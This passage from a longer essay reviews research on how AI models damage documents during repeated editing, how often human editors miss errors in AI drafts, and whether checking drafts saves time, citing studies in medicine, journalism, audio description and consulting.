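Irrelevant files also lowered scores. The main test included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the model did not need. GPT 5.4's final score was 71.5% with this material and 77.8% without it. The difference was only 0.4 points after two edits, so a short trial would have missed most of the effect.

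### Does simple compounding predict the damage?

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. If each round trip preserved the same share of what was left, it would keep 0.943ⁿ after n round trips.

| Round trips | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| 3 | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| 7 | 66.3% | 74.6% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 71.5% |

The prediction works for two or three round trips and then greatly overestimates the loss. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip but less than 1% of the remaining content in the tenth.

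Part of the explanation is that most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips repeated earlier edits. In a separate comparison, GPT 5.4 ended with 66.9% after a varied series of edits but about 87% after repeating a single edit ten times. Once an edit has lost a detail, repeating it can't lose that detail again. A user who kept asking for new kinds of changes might therefore see more damage than in the main results.

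The damage was also very uneven. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure, and these failures accounted for about 81% of GPT 5.4's losses. The model had a critical failure in 13.9% of its runs during the first round trip and in 55.2% by the tenth. If every run had faced the first-round failure rate in each round trip, about 78% would have failed by the tenth, so some documents were probably much harder for the model than others.

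Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of documents lose nothing and the other 30% lose 19% of their remaining content in every round trip. On average, documents would keep 94.3% of their content after one round trip, the same as for GPT 5.4. After ten, the average would be about 74%, because the documents that lose nothing keep it up. That is far above the 56% you would get by compounding 94.3% ten times. The other documents would each have only 12% of their content left.

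Small error rates also add up in finished documents. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, then checked 77,272 financial claims against official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. If errors were independent, then at about 54 claims per memo, roughly 47% to 62% of the memos would have contained one. The actual errors must have been concentrated in fewer memos, so the compounding calculation correctly warns that many memos will contain an error but overestimates how many.

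### How far the editing results apply to drafting

DELEGATE-52 measures unsupervised editing of documents, not the writing of new ones. Its results apply directly to the draft-then-edit workflow when the editor gives the draft back to the model with an instruction such as "move the costs to the end and shorten the introduction". The model may return a complete new version with changes the editor did not request. A word processor's compare function would reveal them.

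After the paper attracted wide attention, the researchers published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026). It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, not a measure of whether users get their work done. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for how much they help.

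The tested models are also no longer the best available. The study's versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 were only 16 months apart, and the final score rose from 14.7% for the first to 71.5% for the second. Newer models probably preserve documents better still, though that trend alone isn't enough to estimate by how much.

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), deep research agents revised their own reports over several rounds of feedback. By the fourth round, they had spoiled about 20% to 30% of the content that had been satisfactory, including some improvements made in response to earlier feedback. Their citations also became less faithful to the sources. Rewriting can also overstate certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that this overstatement built up over five successive rewrites, so a possible cause of the corrosion could gradually turn into an established one.

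More recent benchmarks examine the office files that people use. On some of the easy tasks in *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), OpenAI's Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check, so an edit can be almost entirely right and still contain a fault. *WordEval* (2026) tests for damage to Word documents that comparing the visible text or screenshots would miss. It also warns that high scores on controlled tasks do not imply safe behaviour over long workflows.

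### Contradictions in long drafts

Studies of long stories provide better evidence about drafting, because the model has to stay consistent with facts it made up itself. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker looked for contradictions and had to quote both conflicting passages. In one story, a patient's name was Michael Johnson in the patient's file but Robert Wilson on the identity card.

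| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions found per 10,000 words | Contradictions found per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.305 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 1.300 | 0.34 |

These rates are surprisingly low. The checker found a contradiction in at most about one in eleven of GPT-5's stories. But when the researchers planted 1,000 contradictions in other stories, it found only 55% of them, and about 88% of the contradictions it reported were real. If it did equally well on the models' own mistakes, the true number of contradictions per story would be about 1.6 times as high, or roughly 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

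The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. If every pair of statements were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the number, so most statements could probably contradict only a few others. *ConWriter* (2026), a later study of generated stories, found that longer stories usually carry more risk, but that the number of contradictions per word does not always rise.

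Contradictions often appeared far from the fact they conflicted with. The average distance was about 30% of the story for conflicting dates and times, or some 2,700 words in a story of 9,000, and about 24% for conflicting quantities. Models typically established the fact in the first third and contradicted it around the middle. Contradictions were most common in factual details and the order of events, which matter in a report as much as in a novel.

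Li and colleagues also found that, in two open models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning that the models' probabilities were spread over more possible next words. Software with access to those probabilities could mark such passages for checking. In the same study, most models contradicted themselves more when given a minimal plot than when given an opening, an outline or a fixed ending. A detailed outline might therefore make a report more consistent, although the study tested only fiction.

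Reports contain the same kind of error, but there is less evidence of how often. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, describes investment reports that gave a market's size as $50 billion in the summary and $80 billion in the analysis. Others estimated that a company could win more customers than it was able to serve. *ReportLogic* (2026) found figures in research reports that were each plausible but broke constraints that applied to the whole report. It also found paragraphs that began with "however" or "besides" but only changed the subject. A reader who relies on these connecting words could easily mistake such a passage for reasoning.

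Checking a document for contradictions is different from checking its facts. *TVIR* (2026), a study of agents that write illustrated reports, uses an automatic judge instructed to ignore whether statements are true and count only conflicts within the report. A report that repeated the same wrong figure on every page would therefore pass this check.

People can miss contradictions too. Two professional novelists found only 17.1% of the contradictions that Li and colleagues had planted in stories. But they worked quickly, finishing 200 stories in two days for a dollar a story. Even if they split the stories between them and worked eight hours a day, they had less than ten minutes for each. An editor with more time could search the draft for every mention of an important figure, such as the number of corroded cables, and compare the passages side by side instead of relying on memory.

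## Do people catch the errors when they edit a draft?

The two novelists who missed most of the planted contradictions worked fast and for little pay, so their result may not hold for professionals who edit drafts in their own field. Rules on AI often rely on such people to find the mistakes. Under New York's model court rule, for instance, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must "carefully review" it, but Williams found no body of evidence on how often such review catches legal AI's errors. The most direct experiment on professionals comes from medicine.

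### Doctors editing replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff answer messages patients send through online portals. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice mistakes in AI-drafted replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them.

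Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the replies. One misspelt the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. The average physician missed two-thirds of the four errors, and only one caught them all.

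These figures also imply that, besides the seven to nine physicians who left each faulty draft untouched, another four to eight edited it without fixing the error. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked the facts.

If people caught one-third of the errors, most drafts would still contain some after editing. The draft in the earlier illustration had 120 claims, 3% of them wrong, which is 3.6 errors on average. After editing, it would have 2.4 errors on average and about a 9% chance of having none.

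The figures are rough because only 20 physicians took part. Five of them spotted the problem in the reply about the child, which is compatible with a true catch rate from about 11% to 47%. A larger group would narrow that range, but it would not show whether these four errors resemble the mistakes that models usually make. Williams also notes that appropriate reliance depends on both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The catch rate alone is not enough, because an editor who threw out every draft would catch every error. The published summaries cover only the faulty drafts, so they don't show whether the most vigilant physicians also changed a lot of good text.

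In practice, doctors don't have to use the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found an overall use rate of 19.4% among 75 health professionals in New York. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so low use does not necessarily mean that staff read the drafts and rejected them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low use in real-world pilots, where clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Fewer faulty drafts may reach patients than the experiment suggests, but these findings don't show how many errors remain in the drafts that doctors send.

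### Journalists who filmed the errors

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed a student newsroom for 14 weeks. Five student journalists used a tool based on GPT-4 to turn web articles into scripts for short videos. They edited the scripts, performed them on camera and submitted the videos to an editor, who noted each fault and where it had come from. A major error meant refilming the whole video, and a minor one meant refilming part of it. Two professional television journalists later did the same for four weeks.

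| | Major errors that came from the AI | Minor errors that came from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students (26 videos) | 11 of 15 | 15 of 19 |
| Professionals (6 videos) | 4 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

The journalists had spoken the faulty lines aloud, so they can't simply have skimmed past them. They also said they had edited about half of each script. One professional journalist kept a meaningless line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked about it, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

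Most of the faults concerned tone, length or clarity rather than facts. The most common major fault among the students was a script so positive that it sounded like an advertisement. The study doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the errors that the journalists fixed before filming. It also doesn't show that the AI's scripts were worse than the students' own would have been, since the students used the tool for 20 of their 26 videos (77%) and it accounted for 26 of their 34 errors (76%). It does show that heavy editing left faults that a second reader could see.

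The journalists improved with practice. Every student's first video needed a complete reshoot. Later ones more often needed small changes or none, and both professionals' third videos needed no changes. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to make a new kind of video, but the students also learned to anticipate what the tool would suggest. An editor who gets feedback on a model's typical faults may well get better at finding them.

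### Which errors survive when the evidence is in view?

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* examines individual errors more closely. Its 30 participants described short videos for blind viewers, with the video in front of them. Each participant described one cooking video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four other videos. Half of those drafts came from a model that was given only a request to describe the scene. The other half were much better and came from a system that also used professional guidelines and information about the video.

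| Fault in the draft | Quality of draft | Editors who changed or added the text |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn the paper 45 degrees" (the video shows 90) | Better | 1 of 13 |
| Wrong position for a circle on a diagram of a neuron | Better | 2 of 15 |
| Missing instruction to add baking powder | Better | 5 of 8 |
| Missing instruction to add baking powder | Weaker | 1 of 6 |
| Missing instruction to add oil | Weaker | 3 of 6 |

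Participants did correct a draft that described a horizontal fold as diagonal. Anyone watching can see which way a fold runs, but telling a 45-degree turn from a 90-degree one takes a careful look. The researchers suggest that whether people correct an error depends on how noticeable it is and how easily they can check it. Like the wrong angle, the wrong number of corroded cables in the Aldermere briefing doesn't look odd. The groups were tiny, but even allowing for chance, the finding that 1 in 13 participants corrected the angle suggests that no more than about a third of similar editors would.

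Editing also introduced errors. One draft mentioned "chili sauce", which came from the video's YouTube description. A participant changed it to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce.

### Why do editors accept errors?

Researchers have proposed several causes, of which the best supported is anchoring, or staying too close to a starting point. All 30 participants worked on the video with the baking powder instruction, which appeared prominently on the screen. Of the 16 who wrote from scratch, 14 included the instruction, compared with only six of the 14 who edited a draft that omitted it. If the drafts had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers picked this example out of five videos, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be, but it suggests that some people left the instruction out because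 it was missing from the draft.

Anchoring also affected wording. One participant added a missing action to the description of a clip from the film *Tangled*, but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft had. Another preferred to work without a draft to avoid "bias for observation". Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that the doctors made mistakes because a plausible answer can stop someone from thinking of alternatives. A doctor who reads "stomach virus" may look for better ways to explain a stomach virus to the parents instead of considering other diagnoses.

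Fluent prose may make errors harder to notice. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants revised scientific abstracts, some written by the papers' authors and some by AI. When participants weren't told the source, they made fewer edits to the AI abstracts and found them more readable. The smooth text may have discouraged editing, but readable text may also need less editing, and the comparison doesn't show whether participants missed more factual errors. Those with a PhD edited the AI text more extensively, so expertise may offset some of the effect.

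The same experiment offers little evidence that trust in automation is the main cause. Telling people that an AI had written the abstracts had only minor effects on how they edited them. The effects should have been larger if people were accepting the text because a machine had written it. Trust may matter more in other settings. The journalist who kept the railings line gave the AI's authority as the reason, and 90% of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. But so few physicians doubted the drafts that the study could hardly test whether those who trusted them missed more errors.

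Biro and colleagues also suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Their study didn't test this, as that would have required another group with a different share of faulty drafts. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, far more than an editor would expect from a good current model. If people do become less vigilant when errors are rarer, they could catch an even smaller share of them in ordinary work.

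That would not necessarily cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose an editor catches one-third of the errors in a draft. If the editor stopped catching any, the number that escape would rise by half, and a model that made a third fewer errors would offset the increase. But if an editor who catches 90% of errors stopped catching any, ten times as many would escape, and only a model that made a tenth as many errors would offset that.

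More errors do not always make editors more alert. In the audio-description study, participants who edited the weaker draft, which needed far more correction, were less likely to restore the baking powder. With six people in one group and eight in the other, this difference could easily be chance. The researchers think that editors who are busy with many obvious faults can overlook others.

Finally, an editor may have no source to compare the draft with. None of these experiments compared people who had a source with people who did not. The physicians had the patient's message and the describers had the video, yet errors remained in their edited drafts. An editor without such evidence should catch almost no plausible errors, such as the wrong number of corroded cables, unless they look up the facts.

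### Why omissions escape review

An editor who has only the draft cannot reliably tell whether it leaves out something vital from the source. Suppose a model summarizes an inspection report on the Aldermere footbridge as "The engineer recommended repairs." That sentence is complete if the engineer recommended only repairs, but it omits something vital if the engineer also recommended closing the bridge to cyclists. Because the draft is identical in both cases, the editor must reach the same verdict and will be wrong in one of them, however carefully they read.

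Background knowledge can help the editor suspect a gap. Someone who has read many bridge reports may notice that a draft has no sentence about restrictions on use, but they still need another text to find out whether the engineer recommended any. For other omissions, such as a missing counterargument, a checklist of what the document has to cover might be enough.

Omissions are common in AI drafts. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of AI systems that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. It cites figures showing that 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, while 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts had content that the notes wrongly left out. The hallucinations were more often serious, with 44% rated as capable of causing major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. In a direct comparison cited in the review,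 AI was less likely than clinicians to leave information out but more likely to add things that didn't belong.

In a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, AI-drafted replies had a similar weakness. They often skipped the follow-up questions that a doctor would ask (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). A reply without such a question still reads as a complete answer.

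Software has the same difficulty. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

Editors can miss errors even when the source is in front of them. The parent's message about the sick child contained textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, and the physicians could read it next to the draft, but only a quarter of them flagged the omission. To find it, they had to work out their own answer to the message and compare that with the draft, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

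### A case where human review worked

O'Kane and colleagues also report that human review makes a meaningful difference. In their example, speech-recognition software produced the first version of clinical notes, and the share of notes with significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018).

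Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

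| Version of the notes | Errors of all kinds | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the doctor | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists, whom the review's summary does not mention, reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. The doctors then reduced the remaining significant errors by 49%, but reduced errors of all kinds by only 29%. These are net figures, since either group could have added new errors while removing old ones.

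Most of the good result came from the transcriptionists, who hadn't been at the consultation but had training and the original recording, and whose job was to compare the text with it. The doctors had dictated the notes, so they already knew what the text should contain. That may have helped them, but it's impossible to tell from the study how much, because it had no group of reviewers who lacked that knowledge. The doctors' lower rate doesn't mean that they were worse editors, since they saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed.

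Some doctors seem to have hardly read the notes. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had such blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Doctors signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and their memories may have faded by then.

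The software's errors were also easier to find than a language model's. The average note had about 38, so nobody would have assumed the text was right, and many were absurd. In one note, a patient driving a Camry was "driving an Academy". Zhou and colleagues classed 574 of the software's errors as nonsense, and the signed notes contained only 12 such errors (2.1% as many). Missing words fell from 2,829 to 133 (4.7% as many). They were therefore about twice as likely to remain, which fits the evidence that people catch errors that look wrong more easily than gaps.

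Even people whose only task was to find errors missed some. Two annotators independently checked 33 of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the missed errors were minor slips in ordinary words. No single reader can therefore be expected to catch every error, even with a correct transcript for comparison.

The success applies best to drafts that an editor can compare with a complete source. A reporter who gives a model an interview recording and then checks the draft against it line by line is in much the same position as the transcriptionists, unlike one who asks for an article on an unfamiliar subject. Checking line by line also takes time, which affects whether the workflow is worth using.

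Prior knowledge lets people correct some facts. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, participants edited drafts of their own vows and apologies, and reported correcting factual content in about 31% of the drafts. One changed a "Zoom" call to a "WhatsApp video call". The participants didn't need a source document because they had decided what the facts were. The study didn't count the factual errors they missed.

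### What editing does to argument and style

Editing a draft can also mean improving its argument or making it sound like the person who will sign it. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 logs from the abstract-editing experiment, which used the original abstract and an AI version for each of 45 published computer science papers. Participants had a financial incentive to produce an edited abstract that at least two expert reviewers would accept.

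Before editing, the AI abstracts scored better on the study's automatic measures of sentence quality, with clearer links between subjects and verbs. The human abstracts were more coherent overall, introducing new information and connecting it to earlier points more effectively. Participants made about 300 edits per abstract on average, but the differences between the AI and human versions remained.

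The 300 edits were individual keyboard operations, such as typing or deleting a character. At six keystrokes per word, that would be enough to type only about 50 words. The study therefore shows that the differences remained after moderate editing, but it doesn't rule out that more extensive editing could remove them.

Participants tended to improve the weakest passages and make the strongest ones worse. Part of this may be statistical, because almost any change to a passage with a very high or very low score is likely to move the score toward the average. Still, the result is a reason to leave good passages alone unless they contain an error.

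Among participants with at least a master's degree, learning that an abstract came from AI reduced restructuring by 16 percentage points as a share of their editing and increased the substitution of words and phrases by 19 points. Substitution is unlikely to fix the AI abstracts' main weakness, which is poor connections between their points. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the change to a stigma against AI text, but participants may also have thought that such text needed different wording more than a different order.

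None of these measures shows whether an abstract's conclusion followed from its evidence. The sentences in a text can be well connected even when its argument is bad, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about how editing affects reasoning. Researchers could test this separately by planting faulty inferences in drafts and counting how often editors repair them, as Biro and colleagues did with medical errors.

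The evidence on personal style is more direct. In Baumler and colleagues' study, each participant's edited texts were more like other participants' edited texts than like their own unaided writing. Participants made individual changes, but they all left much the same features of the model's style in place. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks.

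Participants' ratings of how well a text captured their style correlated only weakly with the automatic measure (about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Participants may have missed traces of the model's style, or the measure may have counted features that didn't matter to them. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, most (58 of 81) chose to edit a model's draft, 20 chose to write alone, and three chose to use the draft as it was.

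## Does checking a finished draft save time over writing it?

A language model can produce a draft in minutes, but a fair comparison with writing by hand also has to include the time spent requesting, checking and repairing the draft, and the time somebody later spends on errors that were missed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each need a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts. Writing it by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the model's draft against the accounts, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst spends less time, but the brief still contains two wrong figures that someone will eventually have to deal with.

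### How long should an editor check?

Lijo treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Lijo's example |
|---|---|---|
| q | The chance that the draft contains an error that matters | Varies |
| V | The minutes the editor spends checking | The editor chooses |
| κ (kappa) | The average checking time needed to find an error, if there is one | 5 minutes |
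| R | The time needed to repair an error the editor finds | 10 minutes |
| c | The time an escaped error costs later, whoever pays for it | 600 minutes |
| q† | The error rate below which checking does not pay | 0.85% |

If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With κ at 5 minutes, the editor has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each further minute is less useful than the one before.

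The editor should stop when another minute of checking saves less than a minute later. That extra minute finds an error with a probability of about (q/κ) × e^(−V/κ). Finding one saves c − R minutes, because the editor spends R on the repair but avoids the later cost c. Setting the expected saving equal to one minute gives the best checking time:

(q/κ) × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1

V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

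If q, the chance of an error in the draft, is below q†, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves, so the best checking time is zero. In the example, q† is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If q is 10%, the best checking time is 5 × ln(10 ÷ 0.85), or about 12 minutes.

| Chance of an error in the draft | Best checking time | Chance that an error escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% |
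| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that as long as checking is worthwhile, a better model makes the work faster but not more accurate, because the editor checks less. The finished document improves only when the model's error rate drops below q†.

### What it costs to trust a model too much

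Suppose the draft has a 10% chance of an error, but the editor believes the model is ten times better than it is and puts the chance at 1%. These are the average costs per draft:

| | Editor believes 10% (correct) | Editor believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Repairs | 0.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |

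The trusting editor saves about 12 minutes of working time but loses 33.5 minutes overall. An editor who makes the opposite mistake, believing the model is ten times worse than it is, loses only about 7 minutes per draft to unnecessary checking.

An editor who doesn't trust the model too much can also check too little, because the consequences of a missed error often fall on someone else, such as a client or a colleague. If a missed error would take up only an hour of the editor's own time, q† becomes 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, and checking a draft with a 10% chance of an error isn't worthwhile for the editor.

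Editors also don't know the error rate, q, in advance, so they would have to check many drafts before they could safely skip the check. Lijo calculates that an editor would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors in any of them to be 95% confident that q is below 0.85%.

### Assumptions, and a test on an AI reviewer

The formulas assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the editor sets a checking time in advance and keeps to it. They also assume that the editor aims to minimise total time, including other people's. The first assumption suits a one-page brief better than a long article, which may well contain several such errors.

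The search formula also implies that an editor who keeps looking will eventually find any error, which is doubtful for plausible errors if the editor has no source to check against. Lijo shows that one result holds for any search formula: an editor who overrates the model checks no more than one who judges it correctly, and lets through at least as many errors.

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine financial figures, some with one figure deliberately made wrong. It could look up lines in the companies' accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave this rate correctly, the reviewer missed no errors. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief,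 and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the instructions' time estimates, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an average of 135 minutes later.

Results from a separate test with error rates from 2% upwards also did not fit the formula. The formula predicts a gradual increase in lookups, but in 96% of the reviews the model looked up either none or all nine of the figures. The experiment supports the claim that overrating a drafter leads to faster and worse checking, but only for one AI model that was given explicit costs. It did not test how human editors adjust their checking.

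### Where people have saved time

The best-known favourable result comes from Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023, they gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails, and offered bonuses for quality. Half could use ChatGPT for the second task. That group finished it 11 minutes (40%) sooner than the others, who took 27 minutes on average. Experienced evaluators who did not know which texts involved ChatGPT rated the group's work 18% higher.

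Very little of this came from post-editing. A third of the group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unchanged. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. Those who stayed active longer did not get higher grades, and the group's work scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. Because the tasks did not require precise factual accuracy, the experiment shows only that a model can write a good press release quickly, not that a person can check one quickly. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the saving. If it had taken more than 11 minutes, there would have been no saving left.

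A newer experiment measured how much the quality of the draft matters. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, participants took these average times to produce an audio description of one of the easier videos:

| Starting point | Time |
|---|---|
| Blank page | 38.4 minutes |
| Weaker AI draft | 30.0 minutes |
| Better AI draft | 14.0 minutes |

The better drafts cut the time by 64%, and the weaker ones by only 22%. Participants deleted about 11 passages per session from the weaker drafts, mostly repetitions, and about one from the better drafts. The study also cites research on machine translation in which correcting poor output took more effort than translating from scratch. The better drafts did save time, but the 64% figure probably overstates the saving somewhat, because participants missed some subtle errors that would have taken more time to find.

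Some doctors use AI scribes in their everyday work to record a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then edits. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, compared two of these products with usual practice. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent in notes by 9.5%, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference.

Larger studies without random assignment also found savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, cites a comparison of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments. A senior author of that comparison calls the reductions modest in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation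 Burden* found that documentation time was 28% lower, or about 73 seconds less per patient, when doctors used scribes, though they may have used them for simpler cases.

AI scribes are a favourable case for post-editing because the doctor has just heard the conversation and can recognise many errors at once. Even so, they save far less time than the speed of drafting suggests. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that, in a simulation, scribes reduced documentation time by 69% but did not significantly shorten the consultation as a whole. These figures do not include the later effects of errors in the notes.

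Some reports of much larger time savings leave out the time needed to check the draft. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports a 97% reduction in the time needed to write summaries for applications to test new drugs. One set of summaries, based on 18,870 pages of source documents, took 3.7 hours instead of an estimated 100. But the 3.7 hours covered only the work up to the first complete draft, so the result doesn't show how much of the 96 hours saved would be spent checking and correcting that draft.

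### What happens when review and redoing count

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) calculated how checking affects such savings. The 220 tasks in their main comparison came from 44 occupations and took experts 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast, needing only a few minutes per task. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a result, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's only 39% of the time.

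In their simplest scenario, the expert requests one draft, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. If the share of usable drafts equals the share that graders preferred, the average time with GPT-5 is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The total time includes the model's time, the review and the work on failed drafts. This process is 1.12 times as fast as doing the work by hand, which takes 404 minutes. If the expert instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, the process is 1.39 times as fast.

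| Model | Graders preferred its work | Speed, drafting only | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o would have slowed the experts down, because they would have spent nearly two hours reviewing each draft and then usually done the task themselves. If experts try the model once per task, they save time only when they can use more than about 28% of the drafts (113.5 minutes to review a draft ÷ 404 minutes to do the task).

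These figures are calculated from separate measurements, because nobody timed experts working this way. They are too pessimistic in one respect, since an expert would often repair a faulty draft instead of starting again. Graders also judged many of GPT-5's losing results acceptable, though not as good as the human version. But the calculation assumes that a reviewer always recognises a bad draft, and it leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic.

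Newer models should do better. If experts could use 80% of the drafts, the work would be 2.1 times as fast by the same formula. But as Lijo points out, if an expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft, even a model whose drafts were always usable could make the work only about 3.6 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from faster review.

### Faster, more persuasive and more often wrong

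*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 involving 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, consultants who had the model completed 12% more of the tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32% higher.

The researchers designed another task to be too hard for GPT-4. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

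| | Correct recommendation | Time compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% less |
| GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 30% less |

Together, the consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. Yet graders who did not know the right answer rated their recommendations 18% to 25% more coherent. This advantage held even among wrong recommendations, so a client would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

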